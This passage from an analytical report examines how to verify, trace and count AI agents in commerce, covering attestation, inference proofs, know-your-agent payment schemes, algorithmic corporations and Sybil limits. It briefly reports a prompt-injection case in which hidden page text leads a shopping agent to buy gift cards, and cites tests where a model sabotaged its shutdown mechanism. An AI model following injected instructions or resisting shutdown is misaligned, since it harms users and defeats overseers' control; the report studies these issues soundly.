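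It is tempting to use fingerprints to find Sybil attacks. But many unrelated operators use the same popular models. Suppose a quarter of all agents run one model, and a test matches 96 percent of pairs that really do share it. By the link-weight formula that lenders can use for shared phones and addresses, a match on this model is worth

log₂(0.96/0.25) ≈ 1.9 bits

even if one operator uses the same model for all its agents. If one pair of agents in 10,000 shares an operator, a match raises the probability only to about one in 2,600. A shared phone in the earlier lending example was worth 13 bits.

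A match on configuration can add more evidence, because operators write their own instructions. With White and colleagues' figures for 50 conversations, it adds log₂(0.761/0.073), or about 3.4 bits, to the evidence from the match on the model. The probability that the agents share an operator is then about 0.4 percent.

The test's false matches limit how much evidence such a match can provide. Even if no two operators ever wrote the same instructions, a test that wrongly matches 7.3 percent of pairs with different instructions could add at most log₂(1/0.073), or 3.8 bits. A marketplace that compared 1,000 unrelated agents on the same model would have 499,500 pairs and about 36,000 false matches.

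Exact evidence of the configuration would remove this limit. If only one unrelated agent in 10,000 had an identical configuration, an exact match could be worth about 13 bits, as much as the phone. A match would be worth much less if thousands of operators accepted the same template, as many owners on the ERC-8004 registry seem to have done. An operator could also avoid a match by changing one word in each agent's instructions.

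### Evidence from the hardware

Exact evidence has to come from the computer that runs the agent. Some processors can provide it through remote attestation, which *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes in these steps:

1. The processor runs the software in an isolated area that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change.
2. The hardware computes a hash, a short code that would be different if anything in the loaded software were different.
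3. The hardware signs a report containing the hash, with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The wholesaler checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

Unlike a fingerprint, this method does not depend on how the agent behaves, so imitating the right model does not help an agent pass. It also barely slows the software, according to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026).

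What the report proves depends on what the hash covers. If the hash covers the model, the instructions and the list of tools, the report supports the claims about model and configuration together. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE, a widely used standard for identifying software in data centres, identifies the machine or software container, not the model inside it. A customer could therefore replace the model and keep a valid credential. If the agent sends its requests to a model on a developer's servers, a report from the customer's machine covers only the harness, so the wholesaler needs separate evidence from the developer.

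The wholesaler also needs to know which hash to expect and whether the software behind it is safe. An auditor could inspect the software and publish the hash, which would let the customer keep its instructions secret. The auditor would have to repeat this after every update, and the wholesaler would have to ask for a new report whenever the agent restarted.

Finally, the wholesaler has to trust the chip manufacturer. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that someone could steal the manufacturer's keys, find a fault in its firmware, or extract secrets by measuring the chip from outside. Attestation also requires particular processors, which many operators may not have.

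### Evidence from mathematics

Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer without requiring anyone to trust a chip. The company running the model publishes a commitment, a code that identifies the model without revealing it. With each answer, the company supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve that does this.

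The main obstacle is the computation that proofs require. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a normal system takes to process the input. For an older system, zkLLM, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 249 to 341 times the ordinary computation. If a proof took 80 times as much computation as the answer, proving a random one in 100 answers would still raise an operator's computing bill by 80 percent. FlashProve's tests also used a context of only 1,024 tokens (less than a thousand words of English), according to *Sable* (2026). A shopping agent that compares several web pages would need much more.

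Another difficulty is that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial systems use faster, approximate arithmetic. The two can give different answers, in which case an honest company cannot produce a proof. Song's own system instead checks randomly chosen parts of the real computation and allows for rounding errors. Its commitment also covers hidden instructions, so it can support the claim about configuration.

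If at least half of the computation is wrong, each random check has at most a one-in-two chance of missing the problem, and the probability that 105 checks all miss it is at most 1/2¹⁰⁵. Song uses this many because a cheat could keep trying until the checks fell only on correct parts. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of success would be only about 1/2⁴¹. But a company could still skip just under half of the work and pass. Reducing that share to a tenth of the work requires 691 checks and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Even a less demanding version of the proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

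Methods with less overhead give up some of the certainty or privacy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same one. But its security depends on the observation that different models produce measurably different internal values, and someone trying to cheat might find an exception. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) adds only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of output, but the person checking needs a copy of the model, which they can get if the model is open-weight but not if a company keeps it secret.

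The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it shows | Cost | Whom or what to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | Which known model the agent most resembles | A few cents for a set of questions | The tester's reference data, and the operator not to imitate |
| Hardware attestation | Which software the machine loaded | A small loss of speed | The chip manufacturer and whoever approved the software |
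| Full cryptographic proof | That a committed model produced an answer | Dozens to hundreds of times the ordinary computation | The cryptography and whoever says which model the commitment stands for |
| Checking with a copy of the model | That an answer is consistent with that model | Little storage, but the checker has to run the model | The checker's copy of the model |

Even a perfect proof covers only the model's answer. The operator's software can receive a proven answer and then do something else, such as send the price list to a competitor. Attestation can also cover that software, so it is the better choice for the wholesaler, at least until proofs take much less computation. The wholesaler could write attestation into the contract and run fingerprint tests at unannounced times to catch a customer that routes some messages to another model.

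## Accountability: who answers for what an agent does

Suppose the wholesaler proves that its customer's agent sent the confidential price list to a competitor. Software cannot pay compensation, so the wholesaler needs a person or company that a court can order to pay. Lenders face the same problem, because they often discover that a borrower is synthetic only when they try to collect the debt.

### When collectors find nobody

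After Sam's bust-out, the lender's collectors look for Sam and find nobody. The lender then has to record either a credit loss, meaning a real customer promised to repay and later could not, or a fraud loss, meaning the borrower never intended to repay. According to the Federal Reserve, lenders often record synthetic identity fraud as a credit loss, because the borrower looks like an ordinary customer who stopped paying. Nobody then has a reason to search for linked accounts, and Sam's creator can reuse the identity once the default drops off its credit file.

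A lender that thinks only about Sam's debt has little reason to investigate. Suppose an investigation costs $500 and cannot recover any of the $15,000 Sam owes. If one in ten investigations uncovers a linked account that would otherwise have cost the lender $10,000, investigating still saves $1,000 on average, twice what it costs. Investigating may also save other lenders money, but this lender has no reason to count those savings.

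A shop that loses $40 on an agent's order is unlikely to investigate. If it records only a failed payment, nobody may notice that the same operator has cheated 200 other shops. A payment network could ask shops to report the operator's identifier and the reason for each loss. Like credit bureaus, it would need a way to correct false reports.

### "It wasn't me"

Sam's creator can also pose as a victim of identity theft to have charges reversed. The Federal Reserve reports that some experts think such disputes grew partly because of a 2017 rule change by the US Federal Trade Commission, which let people claim identity theft without a police report. Many banks also automatically settle claims below a certain amount, which costs less than investigating and keeps honest customers happy. Fraudsters try to find out the amount and then dispute charges just below it.

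An agent's operator has more excuses available, and any of them may be true:

| Operator's claim | Useful evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "That was not my agent" | A signature made with the operator's key | A thief may have stolen the key |
| "An attacker hijacked my agent" | A log of what the agent read and did | The operator may have planted the attack |
| "I never allowed that purchase" | A signed permission with an amount and an expiry date | The permission may be vague |

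An operator's claim that its agent was hijacked is the hardest to judge. A shopping agent reads web pages that strangers wrote, and one of them could contain hidden instructions to buy 50 gift cards. The log would show the agent following those instructions, but a dishonest operator could have written the page and kept the gift cards.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent was involved. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, points out that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app, so the business sees what looks like an ordinary logged-in customer. A valid login is evidence that someone controls the account, but it does not prove that a human took the action.

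Paying small claims automatically would be risky because software could file 1,000 claims of $40 and collect $40,000, whereas a person who invents identity-theft claims has to file each one by hand. A shop or bank could still pay small claims quickly, but it would need to count them per customer so that a hundred small claims got as much scrutiny as one large one.

### Tying every action to a person

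*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, the ability to connect every action by an AI to a human principal, from "thick" identity, the ability to tell the AI agents themselves apart.

A story set in 2030 illustrates the problem. A man taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up his internet connection. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, a mapping service denies responsibility, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

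Perhaps someone set a trap, or one agent wrongly assumed that the contractor's network was open to the public. A court cannot decide whether any human was careless until it knows who sent the agent that made the decision. Even people who mean no harm have a reason to hide this information, because anyone who runs an agent might one day be liable for it. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect operators to prefer agents that are hard to trace.

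Thin identity does not guarantee that anyone will pay. The principal may be dead, bankrupt or in another country. It may also be unfair to blame a principal who took reasonable care and could not have predicted what the agent would do.

### A company for every agent

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, whereas many US states do not require the owners of a limited liability company to give their names. A sale would take effect only when someone entered it in a public record, as with land.

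If the café owner had an A-corp, it might buy her grinder as follows:

1. She registers the A-corp and gives its master key to an AI manager.
2. The manager gives a shopping agent a digital token that covers one grinder, up to $250, until Friday.
3. The agent presents the token to the shop with its order.
4. The shop checks the token against a public registry, which confirms that the A-corp exists and that the token covers this purchase.
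5. If something goes wrong, an investigator follows the token back to the master key and from there to the café owner.

The law would treat anything done with a valid token as the A-corp's own act. An ordinary company can argue that an employee was acting outside the scope of the job, but an A-corp could not argue this about an agent. The rule would also settle most hijacking disputes in the victim's favour, since the A-corp would have to pay even if an attacker had misled its agent. This is harsh on an honest operator, but the operator chose how much the token allowed, and a $250 token limits the damage to about $250.

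Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary registration would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to check its credentials. Agents may lie about their registration, money launderers want partners who don't check, and a shop may decide that it is cheaper not to. They therefore argue that the law should require agents that take economically significant actions to act through a registered A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. A narrower version would apply only in areas such as finance and healthcare.

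The duty to check is the strongest part of the proposal, because it gives shops a reason to refuse untraceable agents. It would also be expensive for small shops. Banks spend heavily on checking who their customers are, but a shop that sells $10 items could not, so it would need a cheap automatic check or an exemption.

The proposal is less clear about privacy. Arbel and colleagues say that a shop would not normally learn the owner's name, just as a shop that accepts a credit card leaves the cardholder's details with the bank. But they also want a public record of ownership, and a shop that can read that record can look up the café owner.

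### Objections to algorithmic corporations

An A-corp's owner would normally have limited liability, so a victim could recover only what the A-corp owned. Suppose the owner puts $1,000 into an A-corp and its agent causes $50,000 of damage. The victim can find the owner through the registry but still loses $49,000. The limit also weakens the owner's incentive to be careful. If victims sue successfully in one case out of five, the owner expects to lose only $200 per incident, and may not want to pay $500 for a safety test that would prevent an incident.

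Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally if they gave the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used the company to hide a fraud. Owners would also remain liable for harm they ordered or caused through their own negligence. These remedies are useful after a $50,000 loss, but a shop that has lost $200 is unlikely to sue. Requiring the company to hold a minimum amount of capital, much like a deposit, would help more with small claims.

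An operator might also set up a new A-corp for every agent, so that each had almost nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues think registration fees and capital requirements would discourage this, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has a valuable name to protect, whereas a fraudster would compare the fee with what each A-corp could steal.

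The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that governments should ban businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime. Such businesses might also register wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues answer that a large country could demand proper registration from anyone who wants to sell to its residents or rent computers there. This could work for agents that need a big market, but it would be less effective against a scam that can succeed with a single victim.

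Some readers may worry less about the owners of AI agents than about an agent that behaves well until it has enough money to do serious damage. Arbel and colleagues respond that a dangerous agent would look for resources anyway, and that a court can at least see and confiscate what a registered company owns. They concede that their proposal would not solve the whole problem.

### How payment companies check an agent

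Payment companies are not waiting for a new kind of corporation. They are developing know-your-agent (KYA) checks, which aim at thin identity through contracts and existing accounts. Loosemore reduces KYA to three questions that a business should answer before it does anything important for an agent:

- **Who sent this?** The business checks the operator's digital signature.
- **What did the person allow?** The permission must cover this exact action, and it must not have expired or been cancelled.
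- **What are the business's own limits?** It can cap the amount or ask the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible.

If the answers are satisfactory, the business carries out the request and sends the customer a receipt. The café owner could then see that her agent had bought a $218 grinder and challenge the purchase if she had asked for a kettle. The business's own limits matter most when an agent has been hijacked or does not identify itself, because the other two checks may then reveal nothing.

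The record becomes harder to keep when many services are involved. An agent may use one company's model, another's wallet and a third's price data. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that someone must know who authorised the agent at the start and also be able to show that each important step stayed within the principal's instructions. If the shopping agent pays a price-comparison agent $3, for example, the café owner's permission should cover that payment too.

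The main payment companies already have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a merchant recognise and authenticate an agent. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is meant to show that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. Ant International, the overseas payments arm of China's Ant Group, has an Agentic Mobile Protocol. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol*, it gives each agent a digital identity, certifies what the agent may do, and includes an "Agent Trust Rating".

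On 10 September 2026 the three companies said they had begun work on a framework to make their checks compatible. Ant International (2026) describes three parts:

- **Operator traceability:** each agent has a link to a validated operator, cardholder or business.
- **Shared certification:** each agent has to meet common requirements for security and behaviour.
- **Continuous monitoring:** the networks keep assessing the agent from its identity and its transactions.

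The word "or" in the first part matters because a dispute may require the names of both the customer and the software's operator. If the link leads only to the shopping service, the shop does not know who wanted the grinder, and if it leads only to the café owner's card, the shop cannot tell who ran the software that ordered 50 by mistake.

The framework is also at an early stage, and the companies are still exploring common principles. Each will keep its own checks and make its own decisions, so Ant could still reject an agent that Visa accepts. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, invited comments until 30 September on a draft framework for payments by agents. The draft does not cover KYA, which EMVCo may address in later publications.

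### What the pilots have tested

In November, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) described two pilots. In one, which is live, agents pay invoices that a buyer has already approved. Billtrust, which handles the supplier's side, uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the agent, and the payment company BILL then completes the payment.

The other pilot involved Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed the balance of a euro account in Frankfurt and could request currency trades. Hyundai Card had signed a digital mandate that set out what the agent was allowed to do. An agent at Kinexys checked the identity of Hyundai Card's agent, compared each request with the mandate, and could then make the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it. The companies have completed the first phase, with one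 agent on each side.

Daly gives no figures for errors, refusals or losses, so the published results show only that such transactions are possible. These were also easy cases, because the companies knew one another, had contracts and had decided beforehand what the agents could do. A shop that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent has none of these advantages.

The pilots could still help with a more ordinary problem: fraud systems block legitimate agents. A purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a human visitor, looks like an attack but is normal for an agent. Lev Brodsky of the payment company FinteqHub told Daly that building KYA into fraud systems would reduce such mistakes. Until then, Brodsky expects agents to make only payments that a person has approved in advance.

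*Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Benson Wong, head of digital at JPMorgan Private Bank, has never seen an agent's technology cause a bad outcome, and that the trouble has always come from processes, compliance and controls. This is one banker's experience, but it suggests that a bank should test who approves a mandate and who handles a refusal as carefully as it tests the signatures.

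### Credit bureaus enter the market

Experian (2026), one of the large credit bureaus, announced an agent-checking service called Agent Trust on 30 April. It developed the service with partners including Visa, the internet company Cloudflare and the identity company Skyfire. Agent Trust links a verified consumer to the agent that acts for them. The link also includes the consumer's device, according to The Paypers' *Experian launches Agent Trust framework for agentic commerce*, and leaves a record that an auditor can follow.

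*The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*, from theCUBE Research, describes a service that issues a token for each transaction and a registry that continuously scores agents on their behaviour. Cloudflare checks agents' traffic before it reaches a website, and Visa's protocol handles the merchant's check. The payment company Nuvei has announced its own registry, which also scores agents' risk. In September, Equifax (2026) instead introduced two products against automated fraud, including Signal Score for Email.

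Experian's service is closer to a real credit bureau than the ERC-8004 registry is, because named companies operate it and it starts with a consumer rather than with whatever an agent's owner chooses to write. But once the operator replaces the model, the behaviour score, like any rating of an agent, may reflect software the agent no longer runs. The link to the consumer still holds after such a change, provided the consumer is a real person.

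### When the principal does not exist

Suppose a fraudster uses a synthetic identity named Sam to sign up for a shopping agent. The operator's signature is valid, Sam's permission covers the purchase, and Sam's card has enough credit. The shop checks all of this and keeps a perfect record. When the card company later tries to collect, the record leads only to Sam, so the company can't tell which real person owes the money.

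None of the later checks can correct this, because they test only whether the agent has a valid link to Sam. They may even make Sam look more real, since Sam now has an agent with a history of authorised purchases as well as a credit file. A credit bureau that offers agent checks has to be especially careful, because its own files include synthetic identities. Sam could pass if the bureau accepted a long credit file as proof that a consumer existed, but would fail if it also asked the Social Security Administration whether Sam's name, number and date of birth matched.

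A small error at this stage can have large effects. Suppose 1,000 people enrol, 10 of them are synthetic, and the identity check catches eight of the 10 without rejecting anyone real. Only two of the 992 people who pass are synthetic. But if each real person connects one agent and each synthetic person connects 500, more than half of the agents belong to the two synthetic people. A limit of five agents per person would reduce that share to 1 percent. Businesses may need far more than five agents, so they would need a higher limit and a stricter check.

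Fraudsters can use a shell company instead of a synthetic person, and the larger New Jersey card ring used both. Arbel and colleagues note that companies formed in the United States are currently exempt from reporting their owners to the federal government. An A-corp would have to name its owner, but unless someone checks, a fraudster could name a synthetic person or a real person acting as a front.

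Generative AI probably makes false principals easier to create, but there is little good evidence of how much easier. Fraudsters were already making false documents and social media profiles for identities like Sam's in 2019, when the Federal Reserve reported that some applied for credit in person to make the applicant seem real. AI can produce such documents and photographs with less work.

Reported fraud losses can rise without any change in the number of synthetic identities. Individuals in the United States reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, 27 percent more than in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission data that Apetrei (2026) cites in *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*. That total covers many kinds of fraud and counts losses to individuals, whereas lenders bear most of the losses from synthetic identities.

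### Accountability without showing a name

Most companies that manage agents' identities follow the rule "no anonymous agents". They register every agent and link it to a verified person or organisation. The platform that runs the agent can usually see who that is. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that also links each agent to a verified person but hides that person's identity from platforms and shops. They helped to build the system, and some of them work for institutions that run it. They wrote the paper before the system's public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and report no results from its use.

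The system divides the information among several parties:

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service of the Ministry of Public Security | The person's real identity and a reference number | Any knowledge of the person's agents |
| State Information Center (SIC) | The same reference number, and the agent's public key and identifier | The person's real identity |
| China Internet Network Information Center | The agent's address | Any link to a person |
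| A shop or other service | Proof that a verified person is behind the agent | The reference number and the identity |

To connect an agent, a person opens SIC's app, which sends them to the ministry's service for a face check. The ministry gives SIC a reference number but no name. It gives every other organisation a different number for the same person, so that organisations cannot combine their records. The person then registers the agent's key with SIC and receives a credential for the agent. The agent can then give a fresh proof to any service that requires one, and the service keeps the proof in case of a dispute. For a company, SIC uses China's business registration data instead of the ministry's service.

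Suppose such an agent cheats the café owner. She cannot find out who was behind it, but she can report the agent to the authorities. A legal authority can order SIC to provide the reference number, then order the ministry to provide the matching name. Even during the investigation, neither institution sees the whole link between the agent and the person behind it.

He and his colleagues call this "split-knowledge binding". The split relies on law and organisation rather than mathematics, so a state that can give orders to both institutions can identify anyone in the system.

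### Who should be able to see the name

One argument for the Chinese design is that it keeps people's names from businesses, which could sell them, lose them in a data breach or use them to charge some customers more. Under the split, a thief who broke into a shop's systems would find no names, and one who broke into SIC's would find agents but not who owns them. An official trying to identify someone improperly would have to go to two institutions, each of which might keep a record of the request.

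He and colleagues also argue that a victim needs a name only after something has gone wrong. Public ratings may warn the next customer and technical limits may prevent some harm, but neither gives the victim anyone to sue.

The objections mostly concern the state. He and colleagues state many of them openly:

- Nothing technical stops an improper request if both institutions comply.
- The system does not tell people that an authority has identified them.
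- Each institution can log its own step, but no outside body can now combine the logs to check for abuse, because that body would then hold both halves.
- SIC can see which agents belong to the same unnamed person and build a profile of everything they do.
- On a request from an authorised government agency, SIC can block all of a person's agents. The rules for appeals are not settled.
- A government could begin with serious crimes and later use the system for minor offences or routine surveillance.

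Using the system is voluntary under current law, which weakens some of these objections. But if most services start to require the credential, people who want a useful agent will have little choice but to get it.

Shops could also learn something about an agent's owner by combining their records of what it bought, because the agent uses the same public identifier everywhere. If it books a dentist for one family and orders food to one address, its owner's name may be easy to guess.

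A stronger version would use cryptography to require, for example, three of five independent bodies to cooperate before anyone could recover a name. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but the bodies would have to manage secret keys on a national scale. It would also mean rebuilding the ministry's service, and the state would probably appoint all five bodies. European digital wallets instead let users decide what to reveal. This protects people from the state better, but a dishonest user can choose to reveal nothing.

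He and colleagues propose a test for choosing among these designs. A state-held link may protect people better if they have more to fear from companies, but they should hold their own credentials if they have more to fear from the state. A state-held link is acceptable only where courts can restrain the authorities in practice, and the paper does not say whether China meets this condition. Without that restraint, the system mainly gives the state a list of who runs which agent instead of protecting privacy, so the technical design alone cannot justify it.

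In ordinary shopping, the Chinese system differs less from "no anonymous agents" than it first appears. A card payment can already leave the buyer's identity with the bank alone, and a court can order the bank to reveal it. The Chinese system splits that knowledge between two institutions. The agent is traceable in both cases, and the disagreement is about who can trace it.

Splitting the knowledge also does not prevent false principals. The ministry's face check should make a wholly invented person like Sam much harder to enrol, but a fraudster can pay a real person to take the check. He et al. expect a black market in verified identities, because other real-name systems have produced one. The check happens once per person, so a single recruit could connect any number of agents. If those agents cheat people, the authorities will find the registered person, who may have no money and may not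 know who ran the agents.

Blocking that person would at least stop all the agents at once, at every service that requires the credential. A victim abroad would have a harder time, because a German shop, for example, cannot order SIC to reveal anything, and no international agreement yet covers agents' identities. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them. If they are right, a shop may have to treat many foreign agents as anonymous, even if another government has carefully checked their owners.

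## Uniqueness: how to count agents

A shop that knows who owns one agent still does not know how many of its other customers are agents of the same owner. Lenders have a similar problem when they look for duplicate borrowers, but they can start from the premise that each person has one body and should have one credit file. If a bureau splits someone's record in two, everyone agrees that it is a mistake.

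There may be no correct count of agents. In the faster-internet story by Arbel and colleagues, the assistant and its seventeen copies could count as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each has its own task and memory. The other company's model could be a separate agent because a different firm built it, or part of the same agent because it worked on the same job. The small agents may only be extensions of whatever sent them out.

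### Six ways to count

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, warn that people often confuse four things when they talk about an agent's identity: the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person has delegated to it. A shop could count any of these, or it could count goals. Three cases show how much the choice matters:

- **Two copies:** the café owner runs two copies of one agent, one to buy a coffee grinder and one to find a cheaper supplier of beans.
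- **New model:** a translation company replaces its agent's model overnight but keeps the instructions, the key and the customers.
- **Shopping service:** a company runs 1,000 instances of one agent, each for a different customer.

| Unit | Two copies | New model | Shopping service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the trained model) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Configuration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Instance | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
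| Credential | 1 or 2 | 1 | Anything from 1 to 1,000 |
| Goal | Probably 2 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Principal | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Counting agents by their weights would treat two rival shops' agents as one if both used the same popular model. Counting by configuration would also merge different owners' agents if many owners accepted a standard template, and an owner could create a second agent by changing one word of the configuration. Instances are even easier to multiply. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of instances without tying them to hardware.

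Credentials are the easiest unit for software to count, and technical definitions often rely on them. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a blockchain agent by a unique identifier, its keys, its declared abilities, its degree of autonomy and a reference to a model, which may be hidden. Under this definition, one program with 100 identifiers is 100 agents. The opposite error, counting several agents as one, is also common, because 45.6 percent of organisations run agents on shared keys, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite. They also cite a count of 144 non-human identities for every human one in large companies, but that covers credentials for all kinds of software.

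If a shop wants to know how many customers it has, only counting principals gives a sensible answer in all three cases. But principals are the hardest to identify, and a shop that counts them learns nothing about how the agents behave.

### 88 agents for every owner

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 27 January 2026, registered agents far outnumbered their human owners. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company got into the site's unprotected database and found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and the site could not check whether an "agent" was AI or a person with a script.

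*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of the agents, or 12 percent, had posted or commented. If the 17,000 owners ran all of these, they averaged about 11 active agents each.

Even the number of owners is doubtful, because Wiz counted accounts, not people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts on the social network X. Of these, 31 percent had no followers and another 7 percent had names that looked computer-generated. If every account without followers were a spare belonging to another owner, there would be about 12,900 owners, or 116 agents per owner. But some of the accounts without followers may belong to people who joined X only to register an agent.

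The ratio could also be too high. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human operator as optional, so some of the 1.5 million agents may have had no listed owner. Dividing all of them by the number of known owners would then overstate how many agents each owner had.

Names give some idea of who registered agents in bulk. Among the first 22,020 agents, 31 percent shared a basic name with at least two others, as in "MoltBot_1" and "MoltBot_2". But 125 agents used some version of "Gpt", which many people could have chosen independently.

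### Counting by goals

Arbel and colleagues argue that courts will sometimes need to count agents by their goals. If a shop assistant attacks a customer for private reasons, suing only the shop will do little to deter the next assistant. They expect the same problem with AI agents whose owners cannot watch every decision. They therefore propose "thick" identity, which would sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the bad decision. This requires only that an agent change its behaviour when a fine would make its goal harder to reach, not that it have feelings.

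They illustrate the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty misbehaves, people blame Anna. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not stop her, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty keeps misbehaving, so the law has to punish both and treat them as one agent.

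Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair of twins. If the agent's goal is for its user to get help, it may not matter to the agent which copy helps. If its goal is to provide the help itself, the copies may compete.

Tests by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, provide a little evidence on whether AI models treat a copy's survival as their own. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that this was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some do. But the warning said both that there were no other copies and that the shutdown was permanent, so either could have caused the change.

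The proposal avoids measuring goals. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and they would hold both through algorithmic corporations. Anyone with a corporation's master key could spend everything it owns, so an agent with the key would have a strong reason to share control only with software that has the same goals.

The agent with the key might have instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, while a copy of it has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The agent might let the copy order a taxi to the airport but not spend the money for the flight. A corporation that shared control carelessly would waste its money on conflicting aims and go bankrupt. The corporations that survived would behave as coherent units, and a court could fine one without knowing how many agents it contained.

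This is a clever way round the problem, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would work:

- **Owners control the money.** A human owner can take the corporation's profits or close it down. If the owner never lets an agent spend anything on its own aims, a fine may take away nothing the agent could have used. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that owners of successful corporations might allow some such spending as a kind of salary.
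- **Copies may have separate interests.** Arbel and colleagues concede that an instance may resist its own shutdown even if its corporation survives.
- **Failure takes time.** A badly run corporation can cheat many customers before it goes bankrupt.
- **Two corporations can share a goal.** One could take the blame and go bankrupt while the other carried on, just like Anna and Betty.

The last problem matters because it is the one thick identity was supposed to solve. Market pressure may separate agents with conflicting goals, but it does not merge corporations with the same goal. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to legal penalties, but they do not report testing whether stable units would emerge.

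### What is impossible without an authority

Even if everyone agrees on what to count, it is difficult to check that two identities are separate. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave the problem its name and showed what can go wrong when computers can identify one another only through messages. A computer can check whether two identities are separate by asking an authority it trusts, testing the identities itself, or relying on identities it has already accepted. Douceur's results concern the last two methods, which involve no authority.

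Two strangers can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone. One possible test is a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but very little to check. The tester sends each identity a different random number and a short deadline. Each identity must find other numbers that, combined with the random one, produce a code ending in a given number of binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average work.

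Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

- **Unequal resources:** an attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as *ρ* participants, rounded down.
- **Tests at different times:** an attacker can solve one puzzle, then reuse the same computer for the next, and so create any number of identities.
- **Vouching:** if *q* accepted identities can vouch for a new one, an attacker who obtains *q* identities can add as many more as it likes.
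- **Uncoordinated vouching:** if *C* honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can obtain *C*/*q* identities, rounded down. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers per newcomer, that is 100.

To keep out duplicates, all participants would need nearly equal resources and have to test all identities at the same time. If they also relied on vouching, the number of vouchers would have to exceed the number of dishonest participants. Douceur argues that these conditions are unrealistic in a large network. The four limits are proved mathematically, but this conclusion is a judgement about real networks.

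A test of computing power is an unreliable way to count AI agents. If an honest agent can pass the test on a laptop, an attacker can rent a data centre for an hour and, with 5,000 times the laptop's computing power, pass as 5,000 agents.

The result assumes that participants are strangers with no physical connection, so it does not rule out in-person checks. It also does not rule out limiting the damage. AgentValve, for example, can cap the amount at risk without knowing how many identities a fraudster has.

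A network may also rely on an authority without anyone noticing. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate those addresses. Douceur warned that a change in how these organisations allocate addresses could weaken the network's security, much as assigning Social Security numbers at random weakened one of lenders' checks.

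An authority is not enough either, because it still has to ensure that nobody registers twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to do this, and that preventing duplicates in practice takes a manual or in-person process, which may be slow and expensive. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### What the count is for

For **votes**, the unit to count is usually the person or organisation entitled to vote. A member of a cooperative can safely use a hundred agents to study a proposal if the agents cast only one vote between them. If each agent has a vote, that member has a hundred times as many votes as a member with one agent.

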